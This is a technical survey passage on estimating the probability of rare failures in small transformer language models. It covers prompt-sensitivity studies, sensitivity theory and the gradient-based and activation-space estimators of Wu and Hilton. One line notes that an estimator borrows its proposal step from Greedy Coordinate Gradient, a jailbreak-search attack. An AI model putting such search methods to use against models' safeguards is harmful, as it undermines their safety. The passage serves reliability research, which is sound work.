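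The experiment shows that a model's behaviour can change completely within the region that belongs to a single token sequence. A design point in embedding space could therefore be a true failure of the network and still round to a text that does not fail, so estimators that use embedding gradients have to evaluate the model on actual tokens. The experiment does not show how often an ordinary search would end at a mismatched prompt, because the models are old and small, and Khashabi and colleagues deliberately looked for such prompts.

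### Small edits to a prompt

Small edits to actual text, which avoid the rounding problem, can also have large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million instances, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the scores and the ranking of the models. It also reviews a study that found a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. In programming tasks, *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) found that masking one descriptive function name lowered the share of correct programs by up to 20 points, regardless of how much of the prompt remained.

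*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested the effect of single words on a more recent model, Qwen-3.5-4B. It looked for words in school mathematics problems that seemed to play no part in the solution, and suppressed one such word in the model's internal memory while the model wrote its answer. The reasoning changed in substance in 29.4% of cases, for instance by using a different operation, and the final answer changed in 23.0%. More than half of the changed answers went from wrong to right (13.5% of all cases). These percentages cover only problems where the method found a word to suppress, so the rate for a random word in a random problem could be much lower.

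Hamming distance describes some of these edits poorly, because inserting one colon shifts everything after it and can count as a change at nearly every later position. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), nine of ten dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) were more sensitive to added symbols of this kind than to changes in capitalization. The paper also split the models' outputs into the effects of small and large groups of tokens, and the joint effects of large groups changed most between versions of a prompt. A tilted distribution with one score per token leaves out these joint effects.

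Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked inside 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters for an explanation. They compared the hidden states, the vectors that a model computes at each layer, for prompts with the same meaning. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states of two prompts at some layer and π is the probability of the correct next token, then to first order

|log π(h₁) − log π(h₀)| ≤ |∇ log π(h₀)| × |h₁ − h₀|

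In Llama3.2-3B, the distance |h₁ − h₀| grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the product of the two small. Within each family of models, the average of this product across layers rose with an established measure of prompt sensitivity. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the hidden states most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then by replacing words with equivalents. Liu and Chu attribute the larger effect of typing errors to their breaking familiar words into unfamiliar tokens.

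Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier pulls images of the same class together. The comparison is not quite fair because they scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1, which limits any distance to 2. A distance of 70 can only come from unscaled vectors, so part of the growth in distance may reflect longer vectors in later layers. A linear approximation is also unreliable over such distances, so the product is no longer a true upper bound. The correlation with measured sensitivity is better evidence than the bound.

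These accuracy figures don't measure how far an edit moves a logit margin. When two answers are nearly tied, as often happens on difficult test questions, a tiny change in the margin can flip the model's answer. A target token with a margin of −10 would need a much larger change to become the top token. The studies therefore show that an uncertain answer can change even when the edited prompt is close in meaning to the original, but not that one edit is likely to turn a very safe prompt into a failure.

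### How rugged the score is

Ruggedness is how much a score fluctuates between neighbouring inputs, and biologists use it to describe the fitness of genetic variants. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) calculates it, along with other features, for 155 sets of variants. A search that starts from a known failure needs an easy landscape rather than a rugged one, so that variants closer to the best one have higher fitness.

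*SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts automatically, applies the idea to language models by measuring distances between embeddings of whole prompts. For all pairs of prompts at a distance d, it averages half the squared difference in accuracy. If accuracy varies smoothly across prompts, this average is small at short distances and grows with d. The usual alternative, correlating each prompt's deviation from the overall mean, gave spurious negative correlations because prompts that use the same strategy cluster together and each cluster has its own mean. The measurement covers 85, 96 and 58 prompts on three tasks. With 85 prompts there are 3,570 pairs, or 238 in each of 15 distance bins, which is enough to show a trend in typical scores. But all the prompts had scored well enough to enter the method's pool of best candidates, and this selection removes rare bad prompts.

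Testing every prompt is possible only for very small problems. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) scored every short prompt for networks that predict sequences of zeros and ones, and found many nearly optimal prompts around the best one. It describes prompts by how many zeros and ones they contain, much like the count of marked tokens in the 15-of-33 example. With two symbols, it is natural to treat prompts with neighbouring counts as close, but a large vocabulary has no such natural measure of closeness.

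### The bias of transformers toward insensitive functions

Theory gives more support for regularity, at least in Hamming distance. For a function that maps n-bit strings to 0 or 1, the sensitivity of a string is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, and the average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ strings. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. PARITY, which depends on whether the number of ones is even, is the extreme case because every flip changes the output.

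*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers with random parameters mostly compute functions of very low sensitivity, more so than LSTMs, an older type of network. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explained why. An attention layer averages information over the positions of a string, so one token among n typically contributes about 1/n. Layer normalization, a rescaling step, can magnify that contribution by dividing by a very small number, but only if the parameters are finely tuned. Hahn and Rofin prove that on long inputs, even a tiny random change to those parameters stops the transformer from computing a function as sensitive as PARITY. Training is therefore unlikely to find such functions.

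Hahn and Rofin's experiments agree with the theory. They trained transformers on random functions of 10 bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, and training on fewer strings lowered it further. The theorems concern the limit of long inputs and transformers in which every position attends to every other, unlike the models that generate text.

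Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues proved a related result for text-generating transformers whose position information stays bounded, in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025). For any tolerance ε, each such model has a fraction δ, the same for texts of every length, such that changing at most that fraction of the tokens, but not the last one, moves the next-token probabilities by at most ε. In their tests on a string of 190 zeros, flipping one randomly chosen symbol before the last never changed any model's predicted next symbol in 100 trials.

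They also gave models pairs of Python functions that differed by one token, which introduced a syntax error, and asked whether the code would compile. Llama-3-8B changed its answer for 21% of the 100 pairs, and phi-4 for none. The models therefore usually gave the same answer for working and broken code, whereas with paraphrases the output changes even though the meaning doesn't. Both results are consistent with the output depending partly on the tokens rather than the meaning.

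The theorem guarantees little for 33-token inputs. Replacing one token changes 3% of the input, so if δ is below 3% for the chosen tolerance, the theorem doesn't rule out a change in output from any single replacement. It also doesn't cover changes to the last token, on which Wu and Hilton's repeated-token failure depends.

### Why low average sensitivity does not rule out rare failures

A rare failure contributes almost nothing to an average over all strings. Suppose 8 of the 2³³ strings of 33 bits fail, so the failure probability is 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The eight could form a block in which 30 bits have fixed values and the other three are free, so that each failing string has three failing neighbours and 30 safe ones. They could also lie so far apart that all 33 neighbours of each are safe. The table compares these two cases with PARITY, FIRST (which returns the first bit) and MAJORITY (which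 returns 1 if most bits are ones).

| Function of 33 bits | Average sensitivity | Highest sensitivity of any string | Strings with sensitivity zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 33 | 33 | none |
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | none |
| MAJORITY | 4.6 | 17 | 73% |
| Eight failures in one block | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 30 | all but 248 |
| Eight isolated failures | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 33 | all but 272 |

Isolating the failures raises the average sensitivity by only 10%, and it remains tiny. Any failure set of probability p has an average sensitivity of at most 2np, so rare failures give a low average however they are arranged. To search near a failure, an analyst needs the sensitivity of the failing strings themselves, which here is 30 or 33.

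*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole sensitivity profile, the number of strings at each level of sensitivity, instead of the average. It proves that a transformer with random parameters almost surely has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of sensitivity zero once the length N is large enough, where D is the dimension of its internal states and L is the number of layers. This bound rules out FIRST for long inputs, even though FIRST has an average sensitivity of only 1. The bound does not rule out either set of eight failures, because nearly every string in those examples has sensitivity zero.

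The length that counts as "large enough" can also be very long. With D = 512 and L = 4, the formula gives about 10⁸⁹ strings of length 33, but only 8.6 billion exist. The bound cannot hold until the strings are more than 500 bits long. Consistent with this, Kövér and colleagues found that trained transformers learn FIRST reliably at moderate lengths.

Hahn and Rofin bound the sensitivity of individual strings in terms of how strongly layer normalization magnifies differences. But the bound may not hold for a fraction H/n² of all strings, where n is the number of positions and H is the number of attention heads, which each compute a separate average over positions. With 8 heads and 33 positions, this fraction is 0.7%, or about seven million times a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, so all the failures could be among the strings for which the bound does not hold.

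### Failures that share a problem parameter

The strongest evidence that failures have a usable structure comes from problems with labelled parts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned the names and numbers in school mathematics problems into parameters. In one template, a juggler has some number of balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. Each of the nine templates has about 100,000 versions. They ran three models many times on every version and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong, which filters out occasional errors.

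On the juggling template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the blue fraction was 2/7. If that is one of 20 equally likely fractions, the model fails on problems with it at 16 times the average rate, and on the rest at about a fifth of the average rate. Other models' failures were similarly concentrated. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct tended to convert cups into teaspoons when a recipe's ratio contained exactly one cup of water, although the problem did not call for it.

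Kim and colleagues used this pattern to estimate failure rates with the cross-entropy method, giving each parameter its own sampling distribution. The table shows how many times fewer model runs this method needed than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. The distance from uniform is zero if failures occur equally often at every value of a parameter, and approaches 1 if nearly all failures occur at a few of many values.

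| Model and template | Parameter value with most failures | Share of failures | Largest distance from uniform | Reduction in model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | area of 35 | 81% | 0.98 | 156 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, template 5 | one cup of water | 86% | 0.94 | 6.9 times |
| gpt-oss-20b, template 7 | blue fraction of 2/7 | 82% | 0.90 | 4.5 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | no dominant value reported | – | 0.21 | none |

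The 156-fold reduction is exceptional. It came from majority votes over 16 answers, but the same model and template gave almost no reduction with votes over four answers. In the last row, the model failed on 2.6% of the problems, and the failures were spread out.

Kim and colleagues measure failure probabilities, unlike the studies of embeddings and prompt edits, but they relate these probabilities to parameter values rather than to any of the three distances. The model may fail on two problems that share a blue fraction of 2/7 but differ in the juggler's name, the number of balls and the other fraction. Changing 2/7 to 3/7 replaces a single digit and barely alters the meaning, yet it usually removes the failure. The parameter value resembles a short trigger pattern, except that it makes failure more likely without guaranteeing it. An analyst could find this relationship by tabulating failures,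 without defining a neighbourhood.

Such a table is possible because the templates have only a few parameters with limited ranges and the failures were common enough to observe. Wu and Hilton's problem meets neither condition. On one template, the three models' failure rates were between 0.025% and 0.061%, so a round of 100,000 samples contained dozens of failures. Kim and colleagues left out model-template combinations with too few failures to analyse. Their algorithm uses only whether each sample fails, not a graded score, and keeps its sampling distribution unchanged after a round without failures. If the failure probability were 10⁻⁹, all ten rounds together would have about a one in a thousand chance of containing any failures.

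## Estimation experiments that search token inputs with gradients

When failures are too rare to appear in a sample, we can't tabulate which tokens they share. But the target's logit still varies among inputs that do not fail, and its gradient indicates which token replacements might raise it. Wu and Hilton built two estimators that use this gradient to search among actual token strings and then reweight what they find, so neither needs a design point.

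### The benchmark

Wu and Hilton's transformers have one, two or four layers and an internal state of 512 numbers. They were trained on web pages and computer code. The table lists the eight input distributions, some of which hold a few positions fixed.

| Name | Tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | fragments of hexadecimal code |
| camel | 33 | capitalized word fragments from Python code |
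| colon | 34 | Python tokens, ending with a colon |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capital letters and punctuation |
| english | 26 | English words and punctuation |
| spanish | 25 | Spanish words and word fragments |
| icl | 29 | "A for American R for Return" and so on, ending with a random letter and "for" |

For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens at random from those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. On hex, the 2-layer and 4-layer models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so Wu and Hilton used all of them. The budget of 2¹⁶ model runs is too small for plain sampling, because even a target with probability 10⁻⁵ appears only 0.7 times on average in that many inputs. They developed the estimators on the first four distributions and ran the finished versions on the other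 four, with similar results.

They score an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

This loss depends only on the ratio of the two numbers and is zero when they agree. It is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. An estimate of zero, which the estimators often return, has no finite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore pass each output x through a function ax^c + b before scoring it. They choose a, b and c for each method and distribution to minimize the loss against the known answers. To limit overfitting, they score each target with a function fitted to the other targets.

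The baseline is the single constant estimate that gives the lowest average loss across all targets. It stands in for plain sampling, which would return zero nearly every time. If the targets' probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the best constant is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and its average loss is 2.4.

### ITGIS: tilting each position by an average gradient

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) raises the probability, at each position, of tokens that tend to increase the target's logit. To get a gradient, it represents each token as a one-hot vector, a row of 48,262 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the token's index. Multiplying this row by the embedding table gives the token's embedding. The multiplication also works for rows with fractional entries, so the network's logits have a gradient with respect to the entries.

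The gradient's entry for token v at position i approximates how the target's logit would change if v replaced the current token, up to a constant that is the same for every v. One backward pass therefore scores all 1.6 million single-token replacements in a 33-token string, which would be far too many to run one by one.

Let sᵢ(v) be this entry averaged over many strings, and Dᵢ(v) the original probability of v at position i. ITGIS draws the token at position i with probability

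Qᵢ(v) ∝ Dᵢ(v) exp(sᵢ(v)/T)

This is a tilted distribution, with a weaker tilt at a higher temperature T. The scores should be averages over strings drawn from Q, but Q itself depends on the scores, so the algorithm refines the two together:

1. Set all scores to zero, so that Q equals D.
2. Draw 256 strings from Q and average their gradients.
3. Multiply each string that produces the target by D(x)/Q(x), count the others as zero, and average. This is one estimate of the probability.
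4. Blend the new gradients into a running average, in which each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, and update Q.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 256 rounds and report the mean of the 256 estimates.

ITGIS resembles FORM's search for the design point. HL-RF linearizes g at the current point and moves to a new point, while ITGIS linearizes the target's logit around the current distribution and moves to a new distribution. With normal inputs and a linear score, the mean of the new distribution can be the same design point that HL-RF finds. In the earlier example of two inputs that fail when their sum reaches 8.49, this happens for a tilt with T = 0.236.

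FORM then takes its answer from the linear function, whereas ITGIS uses that function only to decide where to sample. ITGIS runs the model on every sampled string and uses the weights to correct for how the strings were chosen, so a poor linear approximation makes the estimate noisy but not biased. In the worst case, no sampled string produces the target and the estimate is zero.

FORM's gradient describes the boundary at a single point, whereas the ITGIS average describes a token's effect across many contexts. Averaging reduces the influence of any individual string, but it also hides effects that depend on context. If "not" raises the target's logit in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average score is zero. ITGIS also measures the effect on the target's logit rather than on the margin, so a token that raises every logit equally gets a high score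 even though it brings the target no closer to having the highest logit.

### MHIS: a random walk of single-token replacements

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) does not treat the positions as independent. It samples from

Q(x) ∝ D(x) exp(ℓ(x)/T)

where ℓ(x) is the target's logit for the whole string x. Tokens that raise the logit only in combination therefore become more likely together. Drawing from this distribution directly is infeasible, because the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is a sum over all strings. MHIS instead takes a random walk that, in the long run, visits each string in proportion to Q(x).

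Each step changes at most one token. The walk picks a position at random, computes the gradient there, and proposes token v with probability proportional to Dᵢ(v) exp(gᵥ/T), where gᵥ is the gradient's entry for v. It then runs the model on the new string and accepts the change with a probability that depends on Q for both strings and on how likely the walk is to propose the change and its reverse. A misleading gradient therefore slows the walk but does not change the distribution it approaches. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for jailbreak prompts.

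The experiments run 32 walks in parallel for 3,072 steps each and discard the first 1,024 steps of each walk. This leaves 2¹⁶ strings for the estimate, but the walks take 50% more steps than the nominal budget. In a string of 33 tokens, each walk proposes about 93 replacements per position.

The weights D(x)/Q(x) contain the unknown constant, which MHIS estimates from the same strings. The estimate is the weighted share of visited strings that produce the target, where each visited string x has weight exp(−ℓ(x)/T). Strings with a low logit count most, so the walks have to visit ordinary strings as well as failing ones. If they visited only failing strings, the estimate would be 1.

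A single standard normal input that fails above 6 shows how much accuracy this loses. If the score is the input itself, tilting at temperature T moves the centre of the samples from 0 to 1/T. With known weights, as in ITGIS, an analyst can centre 65,536 samples at 6 and estimate the probability to within about 1%. With the MHIS weights, the best centre is about 2.7, a compromise between ordinary and failing inputs, and the error is about 25% even if all samples are independent. Wu and Hilton's tuned temperatures are consistent with this, since the temperature was higher for MHIS than for ITGIS in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, and a higher temperature means a weaker tilt relative to the score.

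### Results by model size and distribution

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The factor in brackets is the typical error by a second measure, the root-mean-square error of the logarithm, for which Wu and Hilton refitted a, b and c.

| Estimator | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1.37 (4.4 times) | 1.70 (6.0 times) | 1.92 (7.5 times) |
| MHIS | 1.55 (6.1 times) | 1.65 (5.9 times) | 1.48 (5.3 times) |
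| Best constant | 2.49 (13 times) | 2.59 (14 times) | 2.62 (14 times) |

Both estimators clearly improve on the constant, but even with the fit they are typically wrong by a factor of four to eight. ITGIS gets worse as the models get deeper, while MHIS does not. MHIS has the lower loss on three of the eight distributions for the one-layer model, four for the two-layer model and five for the four-layer model.

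Wu and Hilton attribute this to interactions between tokens. A linear function approximates a larger model less well, and the larger model's outputs are more likely to depend on combinations of tokens, which ITGIS, unlike MHIS, cannot capture. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from eight distributions and one model of each size. On the 4-layer model, MHIS leads by an average of 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.28 across distributions. On the 1-layer model, ITGIS leads by an average of 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.23.

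Individual distributions differ much more than the averages:

| Distribution | ITGIS: 1, 2, 4 layers | MHIS: 1, 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 2.05, 2.67, 2.31 | 1.40, 1.50, 2.08 |
| icl | 0.80, 1.64, 2.30 | 1.23, 1.05, 0.55 |
| spanish | 1.64, 1.10, 1.66 | 2.15, 2.31, 2.19 |

The icl prompts fit the explanation best. A prompt pairs letters with words and ends with a letter whose word is missing. If the model answers with the word given earlier for that letter, it outputs "American" only when the prompt ends in A and "American" followed the first A. Most random prompts end in a different letter, so changing the first word has little effect, and averaging over these prompts dilutes the gradient. Once a random walk reaches a prompt ending in A, the effect of changing the first word is no longer diluted by this averaging.

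The tuned temperatures also suggest that the average gradient was of little use there. Wu and Hilton tried nine values of T from 0.2 to 5. On the 4-layer model, the best value for ITGIS was 3.34 on icl and 5 on hex, the weakest tilt they tried. At T = 5, scoring 2 higher than another token multiplies a token's odds against it by only 1.5, compared with 7.4 at T = 1. The resulting losses were 2.30 on icl and 2.31 on hex, barely below the best constant's 2.50 and 2.48.

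Interactions do not explain the results on spanish, where ITGIS did better at every depth and MHIS beat the constant by only 0.2 to 0.5. Perhaps many Spanish tokens each raise the target's logit a little. ITGIS's additive tilt suits that case, whereas MHIS's walk has to build such strings by replacing one token at a time.

### Zero estimates for the rarest targets

Parulekar and Liu reran both estimators at the temperatures Wu and Hilton had chosen. For the rarest targets, both often returned zero because they found no string that produced the target. The fitted function ax^c + b hides these failures because it turns every zero into the same positive number b. An estimator that returned zero for every target would therefore score as well as the best constant. Parulekar and Liu also object that choosing a, b and c requires the true probabilities, which are unknown in real applications.

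Parulekar and Liu use a loss that stays finite at zero and so needs no fit. In its roughly symmetric version, an error of a factor of ten in either direction gives a loss of about 3, and an error of a factor of a hundred gives about 16. ITGIS averaged 225, 443 and 707 on the three models, and MHIS averaged 456, 453 and 380. Returning zero for every target would give roughly 600, so ITGIS did no better than that on the 4-layer model. The exact figures depend on the penalty for a zero, which Parulekar and Liu chose. Under the same penalty, however, estimators that work in activation space averaged between 17 and 67.

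The two methods rank in the same order as with the fit. ITGIS is ahead on the one-layer model, the two are close on the two-layer model, and MHIS is ahead on the four-layer model. The fit is therefore less likely to have produced the crossover. Noise in the reference values does not explain the estimates of exactly zero either, because the reference has a relative standard error of only about 48% at a probability of 10⁻⁹.

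Part of the cause may be how Wu and Hilton tuned T. They used targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which are common enough to check with little compute, and note that tuning on rarer tokens would probably help. In the example with one normal input, the best centre for MHIS is about 1.8 when the failure has probability 10⁻⁴. If the failure instead has probability 10⁻⁹, 65,536 samples with the same centre contain only 0.9 failures on average, so an estimate of zero is quite likely. An ITGIS centre tuned at 10⁻⁴ would still produce over a thousand failures in this example. The zero estimates from ITGIS on real models therefore more likely come from gradients that favour tokens which do not lead to the target.

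Both methods also need a separate search for every target. On the 2-layer model, Parulekar and Liu measured 72 seconds per target for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS.

### How far a token gradient can be trusted

Researchers have also studied gradient-guided sampling of discrete variables outside rare-event estimation. The method closest to MHIS is Gibbs with Gradients, which *Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) introduced for general discrete distributions. Both methods use one gradient to score all single-position changes, draw a change, and then accept or reject it. Unlike MHIS, Gibbs with Gradients also uses the gradient to choose which position to change.

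Grathwohl and colleagues compare their sampler with one that computes the effect of every single change exactly. They prove that it keeps at least a fraction

c = exp(−Lδ²/2)

of the exact sampler's efficiency per step, where δ is the longest distance a move can cover and L limits how fast the gradient changes. For an Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that influence their neighbours, they get c = 0.67 however large the grid is. Replacing one one-hot token by another covers a distance of √2, so for tokens c = exp(−L). If L were 10, the theorem would guarantee only 0.005% of the efficiency. The real loss could be much smaller, since the theorem covers the worst case. Their experiments used spin models, networks trained on images of handwritten digits and similar problems, but no language models.

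*A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and Liu, 2022) introduces a method that changes many positions at once. In continuous spaces, the Langevin algorithm moves a point a short way along the gradient and adds random noise. The discrete version draws a new value for every position, favouring values that should raise the log-probability according to the gradient and penalizing those far from the current one. If the log-probability is quadratic, the method converges to the right distribution as the steps shrink, even without an acceptance step. Otherwise, without that step, some bias remains, and the bound on it grows as the gradient gets further from linear.

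Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the gradient is useless. A variable θ can be −1 or 1, with probability proportional to exp(2ε sin(πθ/2)). For ε = 1, the value 1 is e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely as −1. But the sine curve is flat at both points, so the gradient there is zero whatever ε is. The gradient describes the curve only right next to each point, while the difference in probability depends on how the curve changes between them. Gradients in a language model have the same limitation, because the model processes only actual token embeddings in training and in use, yet the gradient describes its response to vectors just beside them.

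*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) examined three earlier samplers that move through the continuous embedding space and found that none samples from its intended distribution over text. One of these, MuCoLa, takes a Langevin step and then moves to the nearest token embeddings. Even in a toy model with two tokens, it missed the correct distribution at every step size.

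Du and colleagues therefore added an acceptance step, as MHIS has. One of their samplers picks a position and draws a replacement according to the gradient, which is essentially the MHIS proposal. If the gradient predicted every change exactly, this sampler would accept every proposal, so its rejections measure the gradient's error. When it could propose any token in GPT-2's vocabulary, it accepted almost nothing, so they had to penalize the distance between the old and new embeddings. The ordinary squared distance worked poorly because large differences in a few coordinates dominated it. They suspect that the embedding space's unusual geometry is the cause, and they used other norms instead.

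With these changes the method worked. Du and colleagues used each method to generate 140 restaurant-review sentences, each 20 tokens long, about particular kinds of food. Their best sampler produced the requested kind 99% of the time, compared with 58% for MuCoLa, and its sentences were about as fluent as ordinary output from the same language model.

MHIS has no distance penalty, but it may need one less than Du and colleagues' sampler does. They sampled coherent sentences, in which one wrong word can make the whole text much less probable. In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the tokens are independent, MHIS uses their exact probabilities, and the gradient has to predict only one logit. The share of proposals that MHIS accepts would show how well the gradient predicts that logit.

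Changing one token at a time is a separate weakness. If a failure requires the last two tokens to be equal, a walk must break one failing pair to reach another. In *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation*, Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) report that proposing changes to blocks of text sampled the target distribution more accurately than single-token proposals on two tasks. Using the gradient to change several positions at once is harder. Du and colleagues tested a sampler that could do this, but it proposed at most one change per step once the text had begun to form sentences.

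Distance penalties remain in use. *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering* builds on Zhang and colleagues' method, and *Discrete-Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Langevin-Inspired Proposals* (2026) applies a similar penalty to the tokens of a diffusion model.

### What embedding neighbourhoods supply

In a continuous space, an analyst can shorten the step until the linear approximation holds. This is not possible with tokens, because the shortest possible step leads to the nearest other token. Du and colleagues prove that, for quadratic log-probabilities and no acceptance step, a sampler's convergence time grows at least as fast as exp(d/2α) as the step size α shrinks. Here d is the smallest distance between two different strings in the penalty's norm. With steps much shorter than that distance, the sampler almost never moves.

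A penalty may also fail to isolate a few close neighbours. Robinson and colleagues' measurements suggest that a typical GPT-2 token has a thousand neighbours at almost the same distance. If so, a penalty strong enough to exclude the farthest of them would make even the nearest one unlikely.

Embeddings do make it possible to rank candidate tokens with little compute. The gradient's entry for a token is the dot product of its embedding with a single vector, so tokens with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same score. This ranking is good enough to beat plain sampling on every model in the benchmark, at least after the fit. But FORM and SORM also need information about how the boundary continues around a failure, which a ranking does not provide. ITGIS and MHIS therefore have to estimate the probability from the failing strings they find. Wu and Hilton point out that this makes importance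 sampling depend on the same search for explicit failures as adversarial training.

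## Estimation experiments in activation space

One can work with the model's internal state instead of searching for failing strings. A transformer computes its logits from a single internal vector, which has 512 numbers in Wu and Hilton's models. Such vectors have distances and directions, and those that lead to a given target form a simple region with a single nearest point. A design point therefore exists inside the model. But D is a distribution over strings, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of internal states it produces, so every method in this space has to fit a distribution to a sample of those states.

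### The acceptance region and its shortest vector

The model's last step is linear. If v is the final state and wᵢ is the vector that the model has learned for output token i, that token's logit is v · wᵢ. The target t beats token i when

v · (wₜ − wᵢ) > 0

The states that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. The model outputs the target when it scores higher than all 48,261 other tokens, so the states that produce it are the intersection of 48,261 half-spaces. Wu and Hilton call this intersection the acceptance region. It has flat faces and is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

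To get a meaningful distance, Wu and Hilton run the model on a sample of inputs from D and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the final states. They then choose a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ and change coordinates to

u = A⁻¹(v − μ)

This is called whitening. The new coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the origin is the average state. Next they compute the shortest vector u in the acceptance region. Engineers would call this a design point. If the whitened states were normally distributed, it would also be the most likely of the states that produce the target.

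Finding the nearest point is easier here than in most engineering problems. Minimizing a squared length under linear inequalities is a standard task, and a convex region has only one nearest point, so a search cannot end at a solution that is only locally best. However, whitening fixes only means, variances and correlations, whereas engineers transform their inputs to be exactly normal. A whitened state nearer the origin is therefore not necessarily more probable.

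A small example has two whitened coordinates, u₁ and u₂, and two rival tokens. The target beats one rival when u₁ is at least 3 and the other when u₂ is at least 4. The acceptance region is therefore a quarter-plane with its corner at (3, 4). This corner is the region's closest point to the origin, at distance β = 5.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Wu and Hilton do not use the length of this vector. Their method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses only its direction:

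1. Run the model on n inputs from D and whiten the final states, which gives u⁽¹⁾, …, u⁽ⁿ⁾.
2. Find the shortest vector in the acceptance region, and let d be the vector of length 1 in the same direction.
3. Split each u⁽ⁱ⁾ into a part a⁽ⁱ⁾ along d and a remainder b⁽ⁱ⁾ at right angles to it.
4. Combine every a⁽ⁱ⁾ with every b⁽ʲ⁾. This gives n² synthetic states.
5. Report the share of synthetic states that lie in the acceptance region.

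In the example with the corner at (3, 4), d is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a sample consists of the states (2.5, 5) and (1, 1), neither of which produces the target. The first splits into a = (3.3, 4.4) and b = (−0.8, 0.6), and the second into a = (0.84, 1.12) and b = (0.16, −0.12). Adding the first state's a to the second state's b gives (3.46, 4.28), which lies in the acceptance region, so one of the four synthetic states is a success.

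With n = 2¹⁶, there are 2³² synthetic states, or about 4.3 billion, which is also the number of real inputs used to compute the benchmark's reference values. QLD can count the states in a convex region without checking each one. For a fixed *b*, changing *a* moves the state along a straight line, which crosses the region in a single interval. After sorting the *a* values, QLD only has to look up how many fall in that interval.

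The estimate is right in the long run only if a and b are independent. QLD also needs far fewer samples when both parts contribute to the target. Wu and Hilton describe scenarios that need about p⁻¹, p^(−1/2) and p^(−5/9) samples. A sum of two independent normal variables reproduces all three exponents, if the target wins when the sum exceeds a high threshold:

| Share of the sum's variance in a and b | Samples needed | For p = 10⁻⁹ |
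|---|---|---|
| all in one part | p⁻¹ | 1 billion |
| half in each | p^(−1/2) | about 32,000 |
| 80% in one, 20% in the other | p^(−5/9) | 100,000 |

The first synthetic success appears at roughly these sample sizes, and an accurate estimate requires more samples. The budget of about 65,000 model runs lies between the last two rows.

By this measure d can be a poor direction. If the target had only one rival, the acceptance region would be a single half-space and d would be perpendicular to its boundary. Only a would then matter, so the n² synthetic states would give the same answer as the n real ones. A flat boundary, which is the ideal case for FORM, is therefore the worst case for QLD. Recombination can help QLD because the target has many rivals, and their strength on a given input depends partly on b. Wu and Hilton chose d by experiment after trying other directions, such as the target's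 own vector in the last layer.

### Results for QLD

With the fitted correction described earlier, QLD had a mean Itakura–Saito loss of 1.70 on the one-layer model, 2.09 on the two-layer model and 2.16 on the four-layer model. It beat the best constant estimate on all three, so it extracted some information about rare targets, but ITGIS and MHIS did better on every model. The published figures somewhat understate QLD's performance. Parulekar and Liu found that the public code for the shortest vector wrongly rejected some valid solutions near the boundary of the acceptance region, and QLD did better once they corrected the error.

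Wu and Hilton found that QLD's accuracy levels off as the number of samples, n, grows. If a and b were independent, the estimate would keep approaching the true probability, so the plateau suggests that the independence assumption is false.

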